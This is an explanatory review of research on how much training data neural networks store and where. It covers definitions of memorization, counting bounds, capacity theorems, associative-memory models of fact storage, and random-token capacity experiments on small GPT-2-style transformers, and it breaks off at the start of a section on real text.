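# What capacity and memorization experiments show about where neural networks store training data

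## Storage, memorization, capacity and location defined

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A language model, for example, learns from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It can then write sentences that don't appear in that text, but it can also repeat some of the text almost word for word. Capacity experiments measure how much information about its training data a network can hold, while memorization experiments measure which training examples it has retained. Both can be done using only the network's outputs. Other researchers examine the network's internals to find the part that holds a given example. Whether a result about how much a network stores is also evidence about where it stores it depends on what "storing" and "memorizing" mean, and people use both words loosely.

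### Weights, layers and training

The network contains numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them, and most belong to neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function (one common choice turns negative sums into zero). Neurons that work on the same input form a layer, and the output of one layer is the input of the next.

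Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. These numbers pass through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how relevant the earlier positions are and mixes in information from the relevant ones. Several attention heads, each with its own weights, do this in parallel. An MLP layer processes each position separately by passing its numbers through a wide row of neurons. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. A component is any identifiable part of the model, such as a layer, a head, a neuron or a chosen set of weights.

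Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that is high when the network predicts the training data badly. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, write the goal as finding the weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ the correct output and $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's answer. For a language model the correct output is simply the token that comes next. The usual method is gradient descent. The computer works out, for every weight at once, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss on a handful of examples, moves each weight a small step in the helpful direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. One pass through the data is an epoch, and a copy of the weights saved along the way is a checkpoint. Nothing in ordinary gradient descent assigns an example to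 a place. One example may nudge every weight in the network, and the next example nudges the same weights again.

After training, any lasting information a network has about its training data is in its weights. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, an article on copyright law with a careful technical section, defend the word "store" but warn against picturing a database. The weights encode information that determines the probabilities the model assigns to text. One can point to the ones and zeros that make up a computer file, but Lemley and Cooper write that even the people who built a language model generally cannot do this for a passage stored in it.

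### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an outcome of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so every halving of the probability adds one bit. Arithmetic coding, a compression method, can use a model to write down a string in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the string, so strings the model predicts well get shorter codes. The decoder must have the same model.

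A string of four symbols, each picked at random from an alphabet of 32, is one of $32^4 = 2^{20}$ equally likely strings, so encoding it without a model takes 20 bits. If a network trained on this string gives it a probability of 1/32, encoding it with the network takes $-\log_2(1/32) = 5$ bits, 15 fewer than without it. Random symbols follow no pattern that would make them predictable, so, luck aside, those 15 bits must be information that the weights retained from training.

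Real text does follow patterns, and this complicates the count. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that asks for $2^{100}$ and answers with the correct 31 digits. A model might produce those digits because it kept them, or because it can multiply. Generalization is the name for what a network has learned about the process that produced the data, and so can apply to examples it has not seen. Memorization is retention of information about particular examples beyond that. To separate them, Morris and colleagues bring in a reference model, which stands for the general pattern, and count only the bits that the network under study saves on top of it:

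$$\text{mem}(x) = -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{ref}}(x),\, p_{\text{net}}(x)\}.$$

If the 20-bit string were English text and a reference model compressed it to 12 bits, 8 of the 15 bits would be generalization and 7 would be memorization. If the reference model compressed the string further than the network did, memorization would be zero.

The storage total is the sum of these bits over a dataset. Capacity is the largest total that a given network and training procedure can reach on any dataset. Morris and colleagues estimate it by training on larger and larger random datasets until the total stops rising, which is called saturation. Dividing capacity by the number of weights gives bits per parameter, about 3.6 for their models. That figure is an average over the whole network, and nobody has measured 3.6 bits in any particular weight.

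### What researchers mean by memorization

Code length is only one way to define memorization. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists seven main definitions and criticizes the literature as inconsistent and sometimes self-contradictory. Four meanings matter for questions of storage.

The simplest is fitting a wrong label. An experimenter takes a picture of a cat, labels it "truck" and trains an image classifier on it along with thousands of ordinary pictures. Nothing about cats in general leads to "truck", so a network that gives this answer must have retained something about this picture. Networks do this readily; they can fit whole datasets of random labels. What the test misses is most of the example. Picking one label out of ten takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, however detailed the picture, and a network may keep the link between picture and label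 while keeping almost nothing of the picture itself. Plain text has no labels at all. There, researchers plant a canary, a random or highly unusual sequence such as a made-up nine-digit number, and test whether the model has come to prefer it over other numbers of the same form. (The canary literature calls the resulting score "exposure". It is the logarithm of the number of possible canaries minus the logarithm of the planted one's rank, so a nine-digit number in first place scores about 30. Elsewhere, exposure means one appearance of a piece of knowledge during training, in whatever wording, and that is the more useful sense for questions of storage.)

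A more familiar test gives a language model the opening words of a passage and checks whether it reproduces the rest. If it does, researchers call the result extraction. Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short snippet of its opening, which is hard to explain without memorization. Short matches are weaker evidence. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can count from 1 to 1000 without having stored any text that contains that sequence.

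In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its public training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. Given 50 tokens of a training passage, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly in 7.54% of cases. The false-positive rate, calibrated on the passages it had never seen, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were not evidence of memorization. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, so false positives made up a much smaller share.

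Extraction also misses text that the model has memorized but will practically never produce. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* and of a newer book by the same author, published too late to be in the training data. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book had higher probabilities than any original passage in the newer one, allowing for rounding, but only 12.3% of the older book would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a text was not memorized. Lemley and Cooper's book-length procedure produced only a plausible imitation of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, but some of the book may still be in the weights.

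Morris and colleagues argue that producing a string does not prove that a model memorized it. In their experiments on deduplicated web text, the extraction rate for training passages fell to almost exactly the rate for unseen passages as the dataset grew. Cooper and colleagues answer that the "unseen" passages may include near-copies of training text, and that a negative result for one procedure does not carry over to another. The two results are easier to reconcile than the rhetoric suggests. Both papers compare passages with text that the model has not seen, but Morris and colleagues report an average over small models and web text without repeats, which are a known cause of memorization, while Cooper and colleagues identify individual passages in published books.

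A third meaning is causal. An example counts as memorized if the network predicts it better because it was in the training set. Vitaly Feldman's definition, as Wei and colleagues give it, is

$$\text{mem}(i) = P_{\text{with}}(i) - P_{\text{without}}(i),$$

where $P_{\text{with}}(i)$ is the probability that a network trained on the full dataset gives example $i$ its label from that dataset, and $P_{\text{without}}(i)$ is the probability that it does so when the same training procedure runs on the data minus that one example. If networks trained with the example get it right 95% of the time and networks trained without it 20% of the time, the score is 0.75. For language models researchers use a version called counterfactual memorization. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it as a gap in average accuracy between models trained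 on random subsets of the data that contain the example and models trained on subsets that do not.

This definition separates memorization from generalization well, because networks trained without the example show what can be predicted from the general pattern alone. However, according to Usynin and colleagues, good estimates on large datasets require several hundred to a few thousand training runs. The definition also describes the average result of a training procedure, while questions about location concern one trained network. Finally, it can miss memorization of duplicated text. If the data contain ten copies of a passage, removing one leaves nine, so the prediction barely changes and the score is near zero even if the network has memorized the passage.

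The code-length definition of Morris and colleagues applies to a single trained network and a single example, and it gives an amount where extraction gives a yes or no. Its weak point is the reference model, which for text is a larger model trained on a superset of the same data. That model has also seen the example, and if it has memorized it, the formula counts the retained bits as generalization. A saving in bits also may not show in the model's output. If a passage goes from 300 bits to 200, the definition counts 100 bits as memorized, but the passage's probability is still $2^{-200}$, so the model will practically never produce it.

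### How much, where, and by what route

There are now three questions: how much information the network stores, which components hold a given item, and which components the network uses to retrieve that item.

The standard experiment, ablation, makes it easy to confuse storing a passage with reading it out. Researchers switch off or reset a component and see what the network can no longer do. Suppose that one MLP layer stores the continuation of a memorized passage, and that an attention head carries the opening words to the position where the layer needs them. Ablating either one stops the network from reciting the passage. If many other passages rely on the same head, ablating it will damage them too, which shows that the head is a shared route. If only this passage uses the head, ablation alone cannot show whether the head stores the continuation or only helps retrieve it.

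Storage of an item is localized if changing a small, identifiable set of components removes the item and leaves the rest largely intact. It is distributed if many components share the item and none of them holds it alone. It is entangled if the item sits in components that general ability also uses, so that removing it damages that ability. Localization is the process by which an item comes to have localized storage. (Many papers also use the word for the search; "location method" is a clearer name for that.)

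A capacity figure measures how much a network stores but not where. The formula for stored bits uses the whole network's output probabilities and has no term for individual components. Suppose two networks of 1,000 weights each store a hundred random 20-bit strings. The first stores each string in its own ten weights, while the second spreads every string across all 1,000. Both store 2,000 bits, or 2 bits per parameter, so a capacity experiment would give the same result for both. Resetting ten weights would distinguish them, because the first network would lose one string and the second would get slightly worse at all hundred.

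This arithmetic does rule out some locations. Ten weights stored at 16 bits each can hold at most 160 bits, so a 500-bit passage must occupy more than ten. But this only sets a minimum. The passage could occupy the fewest weights that can hold it, or it could be spread across every weight in the network.

### Two senses of "when"

"When does localization occur?" can be a question about conditions or about a point in training. Identifying the conditions, such as the network's size relative to its data, the number of exposures or the training method, requires comparing networks that researchers trained differently. Identifying the point in training requires checkpoints from a single run. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, since a comparison of finished networks might show that rare items end up localized and common ones do not, without showing whether the rare items were localized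 from the start or became so late in training. Usynin and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that memorization happens in a particular place in the network and at a particular stage of training, though those studies disagree about which layers are involved.

These two senses are easy to confuse when discussing saturation. In the main capacity plot of Morris and colleagues, each point is a separate network trained on a dataset of a different size. The curve rises and then flattens, which can look like one network filling up as it trains, but the plateau marks a condition of the trained networks rather than a moment during training.

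When memorization starts depends on how it is defined, even though this is a simpler question than localization. Ghosh and colleagues trained the language model Mistral-7B on an artificial language with a known grammar and followed three strings, one frequent, one less so and one rare. When they measured recall with a fixed threshold on the loss, memorization began at epoch 6 for the frequent string, epoch 10 for the middle one and epoch 12 for the rare one. The order reversed when they compared the network with a model trained without the string. The frequent string shares most of its grammar with the rest of the data, so a model can predict it well without having seen it, and the network needs more training to do better than that. The order varies from one language to another, but the measures also disagreed in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali. All of these dates mark when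 the network begins to retain a string, which may get its own location in the network much later or never.

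## What theory says about how much can be stored and where

A network with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{Pb}$ possible settings. Someone inspecting the trained network cannot distinguish between two datasets that lead to the same setting, so they can distinguish at most $2^{Pb}$ datasets. The network therefore stores at most $Pb$ bits about its training dataset, whatever the training method.

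This counting bound assumes that the wiring is fixed. If the data also determine which weights are zero, the pattern of zeros carries information too. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) accounts for this by adding about $2\log_2 U$ bits per nonzero weight to identify the two neurons it connects, where $U$ is the number of neurons.

When the data exceed the bound, a model can't store all of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, consider $N$ questions, each with a random answer from a list of $M$. Storing all the answers takes $N\log_2 M$ bits. They prove that a model with only $B$ bits has an expected loss of at least $\log M$ times the total probability of the questions that don't fit, even if it keeps the most frequent ones. If each answer takes 10 bits,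 for example, a 4,000-bit model can store about 400 answers, and it does best by storing those to the most common questions. The result predicts which facts a model keeps, and it applies however those facts are arranged in the weights.

### Two labels per weight

The oldest exact result is for the number of random labels that a single neuron, the perceptron, can fit. The perceptron multiplies $d$ input numbers by $d$ weights, adds the products and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. Each of its $N$ inputs has a random yes-or-no label, which is one bit.

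Thomas Cover published the count in 1965. It assumes that the inputs are in general position, which here means that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. Let $C(N,d)$ be the number of labelings that the neuron can produce, and add one more input. Each old labeling extends to the new input in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some choice of weights produces it while putting the new input exactly on the border between yes and no, because a tiny nudge then tips the answer either way. Staying on the border uses up one degree of freedom, so

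$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1), \qquad C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Dividing by the $2^N$ possible labelings gives the fraction that the neuron can fit, which equals the probability that $N-1$ fair coin tosses produce fewer than $d$ heads. About half of the tosses come up heads, so the neuron can fit almost all labelings when $N/2$ is well below $d$ and almost none when $N/2$ is well above $d$. At $N = 2d$ it can fit exactly half of them, which gives the figure of two labels per weight. With 100 weights, the neuron can fit more than 99.99% of the labelings of 150 inputs and fewer than 0.1% of the labelings of 250.

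Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure in 1988 with methods from statistical physics. She calculated what fraction of possible weight settings reproduces a set of random labels. Each added label rules out some of those settings, and for a neuron with many weights, none remain at two labels per weight. If each answer must also be correct by a safety margin, the limit is lower.

An ordinary input has a nonzero number in every position, so every weight contributes to every answer, and no label has a weight of its own. A capacity of two bits per weight therefore doesn't mean that each weight holds two labels.

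### Networks with more layers

Larger networks leave more freedom in where to store labels, and the proofs use that freedom in different ways. Vershynin (2020), in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and Rectified Linear Unit Activations*, recounts a 1988 argument by Eric Baum for a network with $n$ inputs and one hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Baum splits the data into batches of $n$ points and assigns each batch to its own neuron, which fits the labels in that batch. Each label is therefore stored at a particular neuron, and the network's capacity is about $nm$ labels, roughly one per weight.

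Vershynin's own theorem covers deeper networks of neurons that either fire or stay silent, of ReLU neurons (which turn negative sums into zero), or of a mixture. Such a network can fit any yes-or-no labels on $K$ points if it has at least about $K\log^5 K$ weights, not counting those in the first two sets of connections. The points must have length one and lie a minimum distance apart, and no later layer may be extremely narrow. Vershynin explains the proof using a network whose two hidden layers have random weights. These layers spread the inputs out until they are almost perpendicular to one another. Only the output neuron's weights depend on the labels, and they fit all the labels together.

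Vardi and colleagues show that a network can memorize $N$ labeled points with far fewer parameters, about $\sqrt{N}$ up to logarithmic factors, provided that the points are separated and bounded in size. Their construction uses very long numbers as weights. They sort the points into about $\sqrt{N}$ groups. For each group, one number stores all the labels in its binary digits, one after another, and a second number stores the points' rounded positions in the same way. Given an input, the early layers retrieve the two numbers for its group. The later layers then read the digits step by step until they find the matching position, and output the corresponding label.

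Memorizing $N$ examples with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters doesn't beat the counting bound, because each weight needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits and the total is still about $N$ bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that such long weights are unavoidable. With $N^{1-\epsilon}$ parameters, each one needs about $N^{\epsilon}$ bits, for any $\epsilon$ up to one half. With ordinary 16-bit weights, $\sqrt{N}$ parameters can't memorize a large dataset.

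Two of their other constructions show more about where data can be stored. Both divide the data into subsets and build a small subnetwork for each, which outputs zero for points outside its subset. The first limits the network's depth by placing the subnetworks side by side, so each subset occupies a narrow column running through all the layers. The second limits the precision of the weights by placing the subnetworks one after another, so each subset occupies a few consecutive layers. With subsets of equal size, the two networks memorize the same data with the same number of parameters and the same precision, up to logarithmic factors, but searching by layer would narrow down a subset's location only in the second.

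### Transformers

In theory, the number of parameters a transformer needs to memorize data depends heavily on how memorization is defined. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) shows that about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough to give each of $N$ input sequences one correct label, almost regardless of sequence length. The proof assumes that token vectors are bounded and well separated, and it uses MLP stacks far deeper than the single MLP layer that usually follows an attention layer. If every position in every sequence of length $n$ needs its own label, the number of parameters rises to about $\sqrt{nN}$. Kajitsuka and Sato conclude that attention identifies sequences efficiently and that the bottleneck is attaching the labels, which the MLP layers do.

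In *Next-token prediction capacity*, Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) study a one-layer transformer that must reproduce the entire probability distribution over the next token for each context. With $k$ parameters and a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens, the maximum number of contexts is about $k/(\omega-1)$, up to a constant factor. This is consistent with each distribution having $\omega-1$ free numbers. In the proof, attention only gives every context a different number. The MLP's first matrix can be almost any matrix, and its last matrix, found by solving a system of linear equations, stores the distributions. Madden and colleagues get the same capacity, up to a constant, when they replace attention with a weighted average of the tokens.

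These results all prove that suitable weights exist. A mathematician can choose those weights using the whole dataset, but gradient descent has to reach them in small steps from a random start. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether standard training can memorize $N$ points with far fewer than $N$ parameters. Madden and colleagues train their model and find that about the minimum number of parameters is enough to reach the lowest possible loss. However, many different sets of weights reach that loss, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will find.

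Occasionally the counting bound alone narrows down where a trained network stores information. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form subject, relation, object. Each entity had its own token, and an embedding table held the list of numbers representing each token. In the largest experiment, the network memorized 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits, with 4,617 parameters outside the table. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters could hold no more than 148,000 bits, so the embedding table must hold at least about 552,000.

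The table makes up 99% of that network, so this locates the facts only coarsely and doesn't show which rows hold a given fact. The location also depends on the design. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 144 entities with 64 relations. The table then had far fewer rows, and the smallest width that worked rose from 6 to about 46, which suggests that the rest of the network took over much of the storage.

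### Facts as a sum of outer products

Associative memory is a more concrete picture of how a matrix of weights might store facts. Suppose that each input $x$ has an embedding $e_x$, a list of $d$ numbers that serves as a key, and each answer $y$ has a list $u_y$. To store the fact that $x$ goes with $y$, form the outer product $u_y e_x^\top$, a $d \times d$ grid in which each entry is one number from $u_y$ times one number from $e_x$. To store many facts, add up their grids:

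$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top,$$

where $f(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$. To recall a fact, multiply $W$ by its key:

$$W e_x = u_{f(x)}\,(e_x \cdot e_x) + \sum_{x' \neq x} u_{f(x')}\,(e_{x'} \cdot e_x).$$

If the keys have length one, the first term is the answer's vector. The rest is interference from the other facts, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with $e_x$. The network compares the result with the vector of every possible answer and picks the best match. Suppose two facts, Paris–France and Rome–Italy, have keys that overlap by 0.6 and perpendicular answer vectors. Asking about Paris then gives a score of 1 for France and 0.6 for Italy, so the network picks the right answer despite the interference.

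Interference grows as facts accumulate. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each unrelated fact adds the product of a key overlap and an answer overlap, which is about $1/d$ with a random sign, so $N$ facts add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The correct answer scores about 1. With $d = 1{,}000$, the interference is about 0.1 after 10,000 facts and as large as the signal after a million. Errors begin before that, because the correct answer has to outscore thousands of wrong ones, some of which will score high by chance. Nichani and colleagues prove that if the embeddings are random and no two inputs share an answer, the matrix can store $N$ facts when $d^2$ exceeds $N$ by a logarithmic factor, so capacity is nearly proportional to the number of weights. They prove a similar result for an MLP. Unlike the long-number constructions, these memories work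 at ordinary precision, and a single gradient step on a simple loss produces the matrix $W$.

Each fact's outer product generally has a nonzero number in every entry of this matrix, so resetting a few entries slightly weakens all the facts and removes none of them. By that test, storage is distributed. But subtracting one fact's outer product removes that fact and makes the others slightly less noisy, so each fact has a definite direction in the matrix even though it has no weights of its own.

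Each key can also have a single nonzero entry, so that each fact occupies one column and erasing that column removes only that fact. In this model, localizing storage this way reduces the matrix's capacity from nearly $d^2$ facts to $d$, because there are only $d$ such keys. A matrix that stores far fewer facts than its limit could use either arrangement.

### Attention and the MLP as substitutes

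Nichani and colleagues then give two ways to build a complete one-layer transformer from these memories. The transformer receives a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", placed among irrelevant tokens, and must output the answer.

In one construction, attention stores the facts. Part of each attention head selects which tokens to read, and its value and output matrices determine what to pass on. Nichani and colleagues use those matrices as an associative memory that maps "France" to a mixture of every answer about France, and "capital" to a mixture of all the capitals. Paris is in both mixtures, so it gets the highest score. In the other construction, attention only selects the two tokens and adds their embeddings, and the MLP maps the sum to Paris.

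The facts can therefore be stored in either of two places, as long as that place has about as many parameters as there are facts, up to logarithmic factors. But wherever the facts are stored, attention still has to find the subject and relation among the irrelevant tokens, which requires a total head size that grows with the number of subjects plus the number of relations. If attention stores the facts, the embeddings must also be long enough to hold the mixtures.

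Nichani and colleagues tested this by training models of many shapes. The number of facts that a model could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of parameters, whether they were in attention or in the MLP. On a set of 1,024 facts, models could trade MLP parameters for attention parameters and stay near perfect accuracy, as long as attention was large enough for the search. The claim that the two can replace each other therefore holds for storage, but an MLP can't take over the search. (Other researchers have trained models with no MLP layers at all.)

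The experiment varied the room available in each part and measured total accuracy, so it doesn't show where a model with ample room in both stored a particular fact. Nichani and colleagues suspect that such models use both, and leave testing this in larger models to future work. They also analyze training in a simplified model with many more subjects than relations. At an intermediate stage, the model has learned only the relation, and answers a question about the capital of France with a random capital. This shows the order in which the model learns, but not where facts would be stored in a model with more than one place for them, because this one has a single attention head and no MLP.

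### The same storage in different places

The gap between amount and place is easiest to see in a network with just two matrices. Both receive the input $x$, and the network adds their outputs:

$$\text{output} = Ax + Bx = (A+B)x.$$

Suppose the training data require $A + B = M$. Then $A = tM$ and $B = (1-t)M$ is a solution for every $t$ between 0 and 1. Changing $t$ doesn't change the output for any input, so the probabilities stay the same, as does the number of stored bits under any definition that uses only outputs.

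The effect of ablating $A$ depends on the split. Setting $A$ to zero leaves an output of $(1-t)Mx$, which is zero at $t = 1$ and unchanged from the original at $t = 0$. At $t = 1/2$, every score falls by half, so the highest score stays the highest and the network gives the same answers with less confidence. Ablating $B$ instead would do the same, so an experimenter who counted only correct answers could conclude that neither matrix stores anything.

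Training picks one of these splits for reasons unrelated to the amount stored. The loss depends only on $A+B$, so its gradient $G$ is the same for both matrices. Let them start at zero, with learning rates (step sizes) $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$, and make the steps infinitely small, an idealization called gradient flow. At every moment $A$ changes at the rate $-\eta_A G$ and $B$ at the rate $-\eta_B G$. The two matrices therefore stay in a fixed proportion, and training ends at

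$$A = \frac{\eta_A}{\eta_A+\eta_B}M, \qquad B = \frac{\eta_B}{\eta_A+\eta_B}M.$$

If both matrices start at zero and have equal learning rates, each ends up holding half of every fact. If $A$'s learning rate is nine times $B$'s, $A$ ends up holding 90%. The sum $A+B$ follows the same path in both cases, only at a different speed, so the finished networks behave identically. If the matrices don't start at zero, the split also depends on their starting values.

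Attention and MLP layers are not interchangeable matrices, and in a real transformer the split could shift during training in ways that this example rules out. But the example shows that knowing how much is stored isn't enough to determine where it is stored. The counting bound excludes a split only when one matrix is too small for its share. For instance, if $M$ contained more bits than $A$ could hold, $t = 1$ would be impossible.

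### Writing the weights by hand

A public challenge from 2026 tests how well anyone understands how trained networks store facts. Contestants must set the weights of a small network by an explicit recipe, without gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimizer, so that it memorizes as many random facts as a trained network of the same size can learn. Each fact assigns a random label to a pair of tokens.

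The organizers first trained many versions of a one-layer transformer to see which parts mattered. Adding an MLP let the network learn between 60% and 373% more facts. Learned attention worked no better than adding up a separate embedding for each position, and usually worse, probably because it was harder to train. They therefore reduced the problem to embeddings, one row of ReLU neurons and an output matrix.

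Their own recipe assigns a set of neurons to each label. The sets overlap because there are more labels than neurons. The recipe then picks input weights of −1, 0 or 1 so that each fact leaves every neuron assigned to its label inactive. Active neurons lower the scores of the labels they are assigned to, so the correct label scores exactly zero and wrong labels usually score below zero. At 90% accuracy, the number of facts stored grows with network size almost as fast as in trained networks, but is about 9.7 times smaller. If gradient descent sets the output weights and only the input weights follow the recipe, the number is about 3.5 times smaller. At 100% accuracy, the gap between the fully handwritten network and trained networks widens as network size increases.

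Closing the gap wouldn't settle the matter, because the trained networks seem to mark a label with active neurons, whereas the recipe uses inactive ones. The organizers also found a recipe that stores a label for every possible pair of tokens if the network has one more neuron than there are input tokens. The extra neuron is always on and helps the output matrix read the label. The first token switches off all but one of the other neurons, and the second token writes the label into the one that remains. Each fact is stored in a single weight. The organizers doubt that training would ever find this solution. It is therefore evidence that the architecture permits perfectly localized storage, but not that trained networks use it.

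### A geometry instead of a table

The associative picture treats embeddings as arbitrary keys and puts the facts in the matrix between them. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) argue that trained networks often store facts in the arrangement of the embeddings instead, with related items close together. They call this geometric memory. In an associative lookup table, the score that links $u$ to $v$ is $\Phi(u)^\top W \Phi(v)$, where $\Phi$ gives the embeddings and $W$ holds the facts. In the simplest form of geometric memory, the score is just $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$.

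Their main evidence comes from a graph with many separate branches of equal length leading out from a center. The model learns which points are neighbors. Then it is given the far end of a branch and has to name the first point on the path there from the center. If the model stored the neighbors in a lookup table, it would have to trace the branch back one step at a time, and training doesn't reward the intermediate steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning this should take time exponential in the length of the branch. Yet transformers trained on three quarters of the branches reached up to 100% accuracy on the rest, in graphs of up to 50,000 points. The embeddings of the two ends of a branch had moved close together, which reduces the problem to one step.

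Neither the path-finding task nor an inability to memorize a lookup table explains the geometry well. The geometry also appeared when the model learned only pairs of neighbors. When the researchers froze the embeddings in small models, one trainable layer memorized the same neighbors as a lookup table. In wide models on tiny graphs, this took two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. For a simpler two-layer model, the researchers attribute the geometry to gradient descent's tendency to favor the graph's broad structure, but they leave the question open for transformers. Geometry may also matter less in capacity experiments, because their random data is chosen to have no overall structure, while these graphs have a strong one.

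If facts are stored this way, removing one is harder than deleting an entry. An embedding's position determines its closeness to every other item, including items that never appeared beside it in training. Moving it to break one link disturbs the others, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect this to limit attempts to edit or delete individual facts. The frozen-embedding experiment is a counterpart, in trained networks, to the two-matrix example. The same architecture memorized the same neighbors in the middle layer when the embeddings were frozen and in the embeddings when they could move.

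## Measuring how many bits a language model stores

Theorems about capacity concern the best possible setting of the weights. To find out how much gradient descent stores in practice, researchers train networks on data that no network could predict without memorizing it. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit random labels. If a network fits random labels for 50,000 pictures, with ten possible labels, it must store at least 50,000 × 3.3 bits, or about 166,000 bits, and it might have been able to fit more.

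Also in 2017, Devansh Arpit and colleagues distinguished what an architecture could represent from its effective capacity, which also depends on the training procedure. Morris and colleagues note that training time had a strong effect. The data mattered too. According to Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), larger capacity helped networks fit noisy data faster, more than it did for real data. A capacity figure therefore describes a network, a training procedure and a kind of data together.

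### Random tokens

Morris and colleagues build their datasets from sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token independently and uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits, and each sequence carries 704. In general, $N$ sequences of $S$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ carry $NS\log_2 V$ bits.

After training, the researchers add up the code lengths of the same sequences under the network and subtract the sum from the information in the dataset:

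$$\text{stored bits} = NS\log_2 V - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(-\log_2 p_{\text{net}}(x_i)\right).$$

Random tokens contain no patterns to generalize from, so the whole saving in bits counts as memorization. The network's capacity is the largest total memorized from any single dataset, across a range of dataset sizes.

The researchers did this for small transformers modeled on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with one to eight layers. The largest network in their table of capacities has 6.86 million parameters and stored $2.51 \times 10^7$ bits when they trained it with 16-bit numbers. That is as much information as about 35,700 sequences contain. (Elsewhere the paper gives about 3.6 million bits for a model of roughly this size, and 23.9 megabytes in a caption. Only the table's figure fits the paper's main result of about 3.6 bits per parameter.)

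The network can spread its 25.1 million bits of storage over more than the 35,700 sequences it could hold in full. If it trains on 100,000 sequences, or 70.4 million bits, the code must still supply an average of 453 bits per sequence. If the saving is even across tokens, the network has narrowed each token from 2,048 equally likely candidates to the equivalent of about 135. It would then be practically unable to recite any of its training data, despite storing 25 million bits about it.

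Morris and colleagues found something close to this even spread. They trained a smaller network on 16,384 random sequences, about three times what it could hold, and plotted how well it compressed each one. The results formed a bell curve that overlapped only slightly with the curve for unseen sequences. The network had therefore stored some information about most of its training sequences, instead of storing a third of them in full and ignoring the rest. This doesn't imply that the information was also spread evenly over the network's weights.

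Across the 16-bit networks, capacity rose by about 3.6 bits for each added parameter. The average in the table is 3.51 bits per parameter, with individual networks between 2.86 and 3.94. This is a little over a fifth of the counting bound. Training with 32-bit numbers doubled the size of the weights but raised the average only to 3.83, so the networks did not use most of the extra precision for storage.

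By the counting bound, fully storing a 704-bit sequence takes at least 44 weights of 16 bits each. Dividing 704 by 3.51 bits per parameter gives about 200 weights, but that isn't a minimum, because 3.51 is an average.

The measured capacities are lower bounds for two reasons. Gradient descent may miss weights that would store more, and adding up the savings for each sequence can miss information about several sequences together. For instance, a network might store the fact that two random sequences begin with the same token, which is information about the pair but not about either sequence alone. Morris and colleagues prove that for independent examples, the sum of the information stored about each example never exceeds the information stored about the whole dataset.

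Large datasets also got less training per sequence. Every run lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so the network trained on each sequence about 57,000 times when the dataset had 35,700 sequences, but only about 250 times when it had 8 million. On the two largest datasets, of roughly 4 and 8 million sequences, the network stored about 18% and 45% less than at the plateau. Morris and colleagues expect that more training would have raised these totals toward capacity.

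As a check, the researchers kept the number of sequences at 4,096 and changed their length. They predicted that the network would store all the data until it reached capacity, and no more after that. With sequences of four tokens, the data contained about 180,000 bits and the network stored 173,000. With sequences of 64 tokens or more, the amount stored leveled off at around 2.3 or 2.4 million bits. The predictions were off by 1.7% on average, and by 1.8% when the researchers varied the vocabulary. The plateau therefore depends on the amount of information in the data, whether it comes from more sequences or longer ones.

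### Real text

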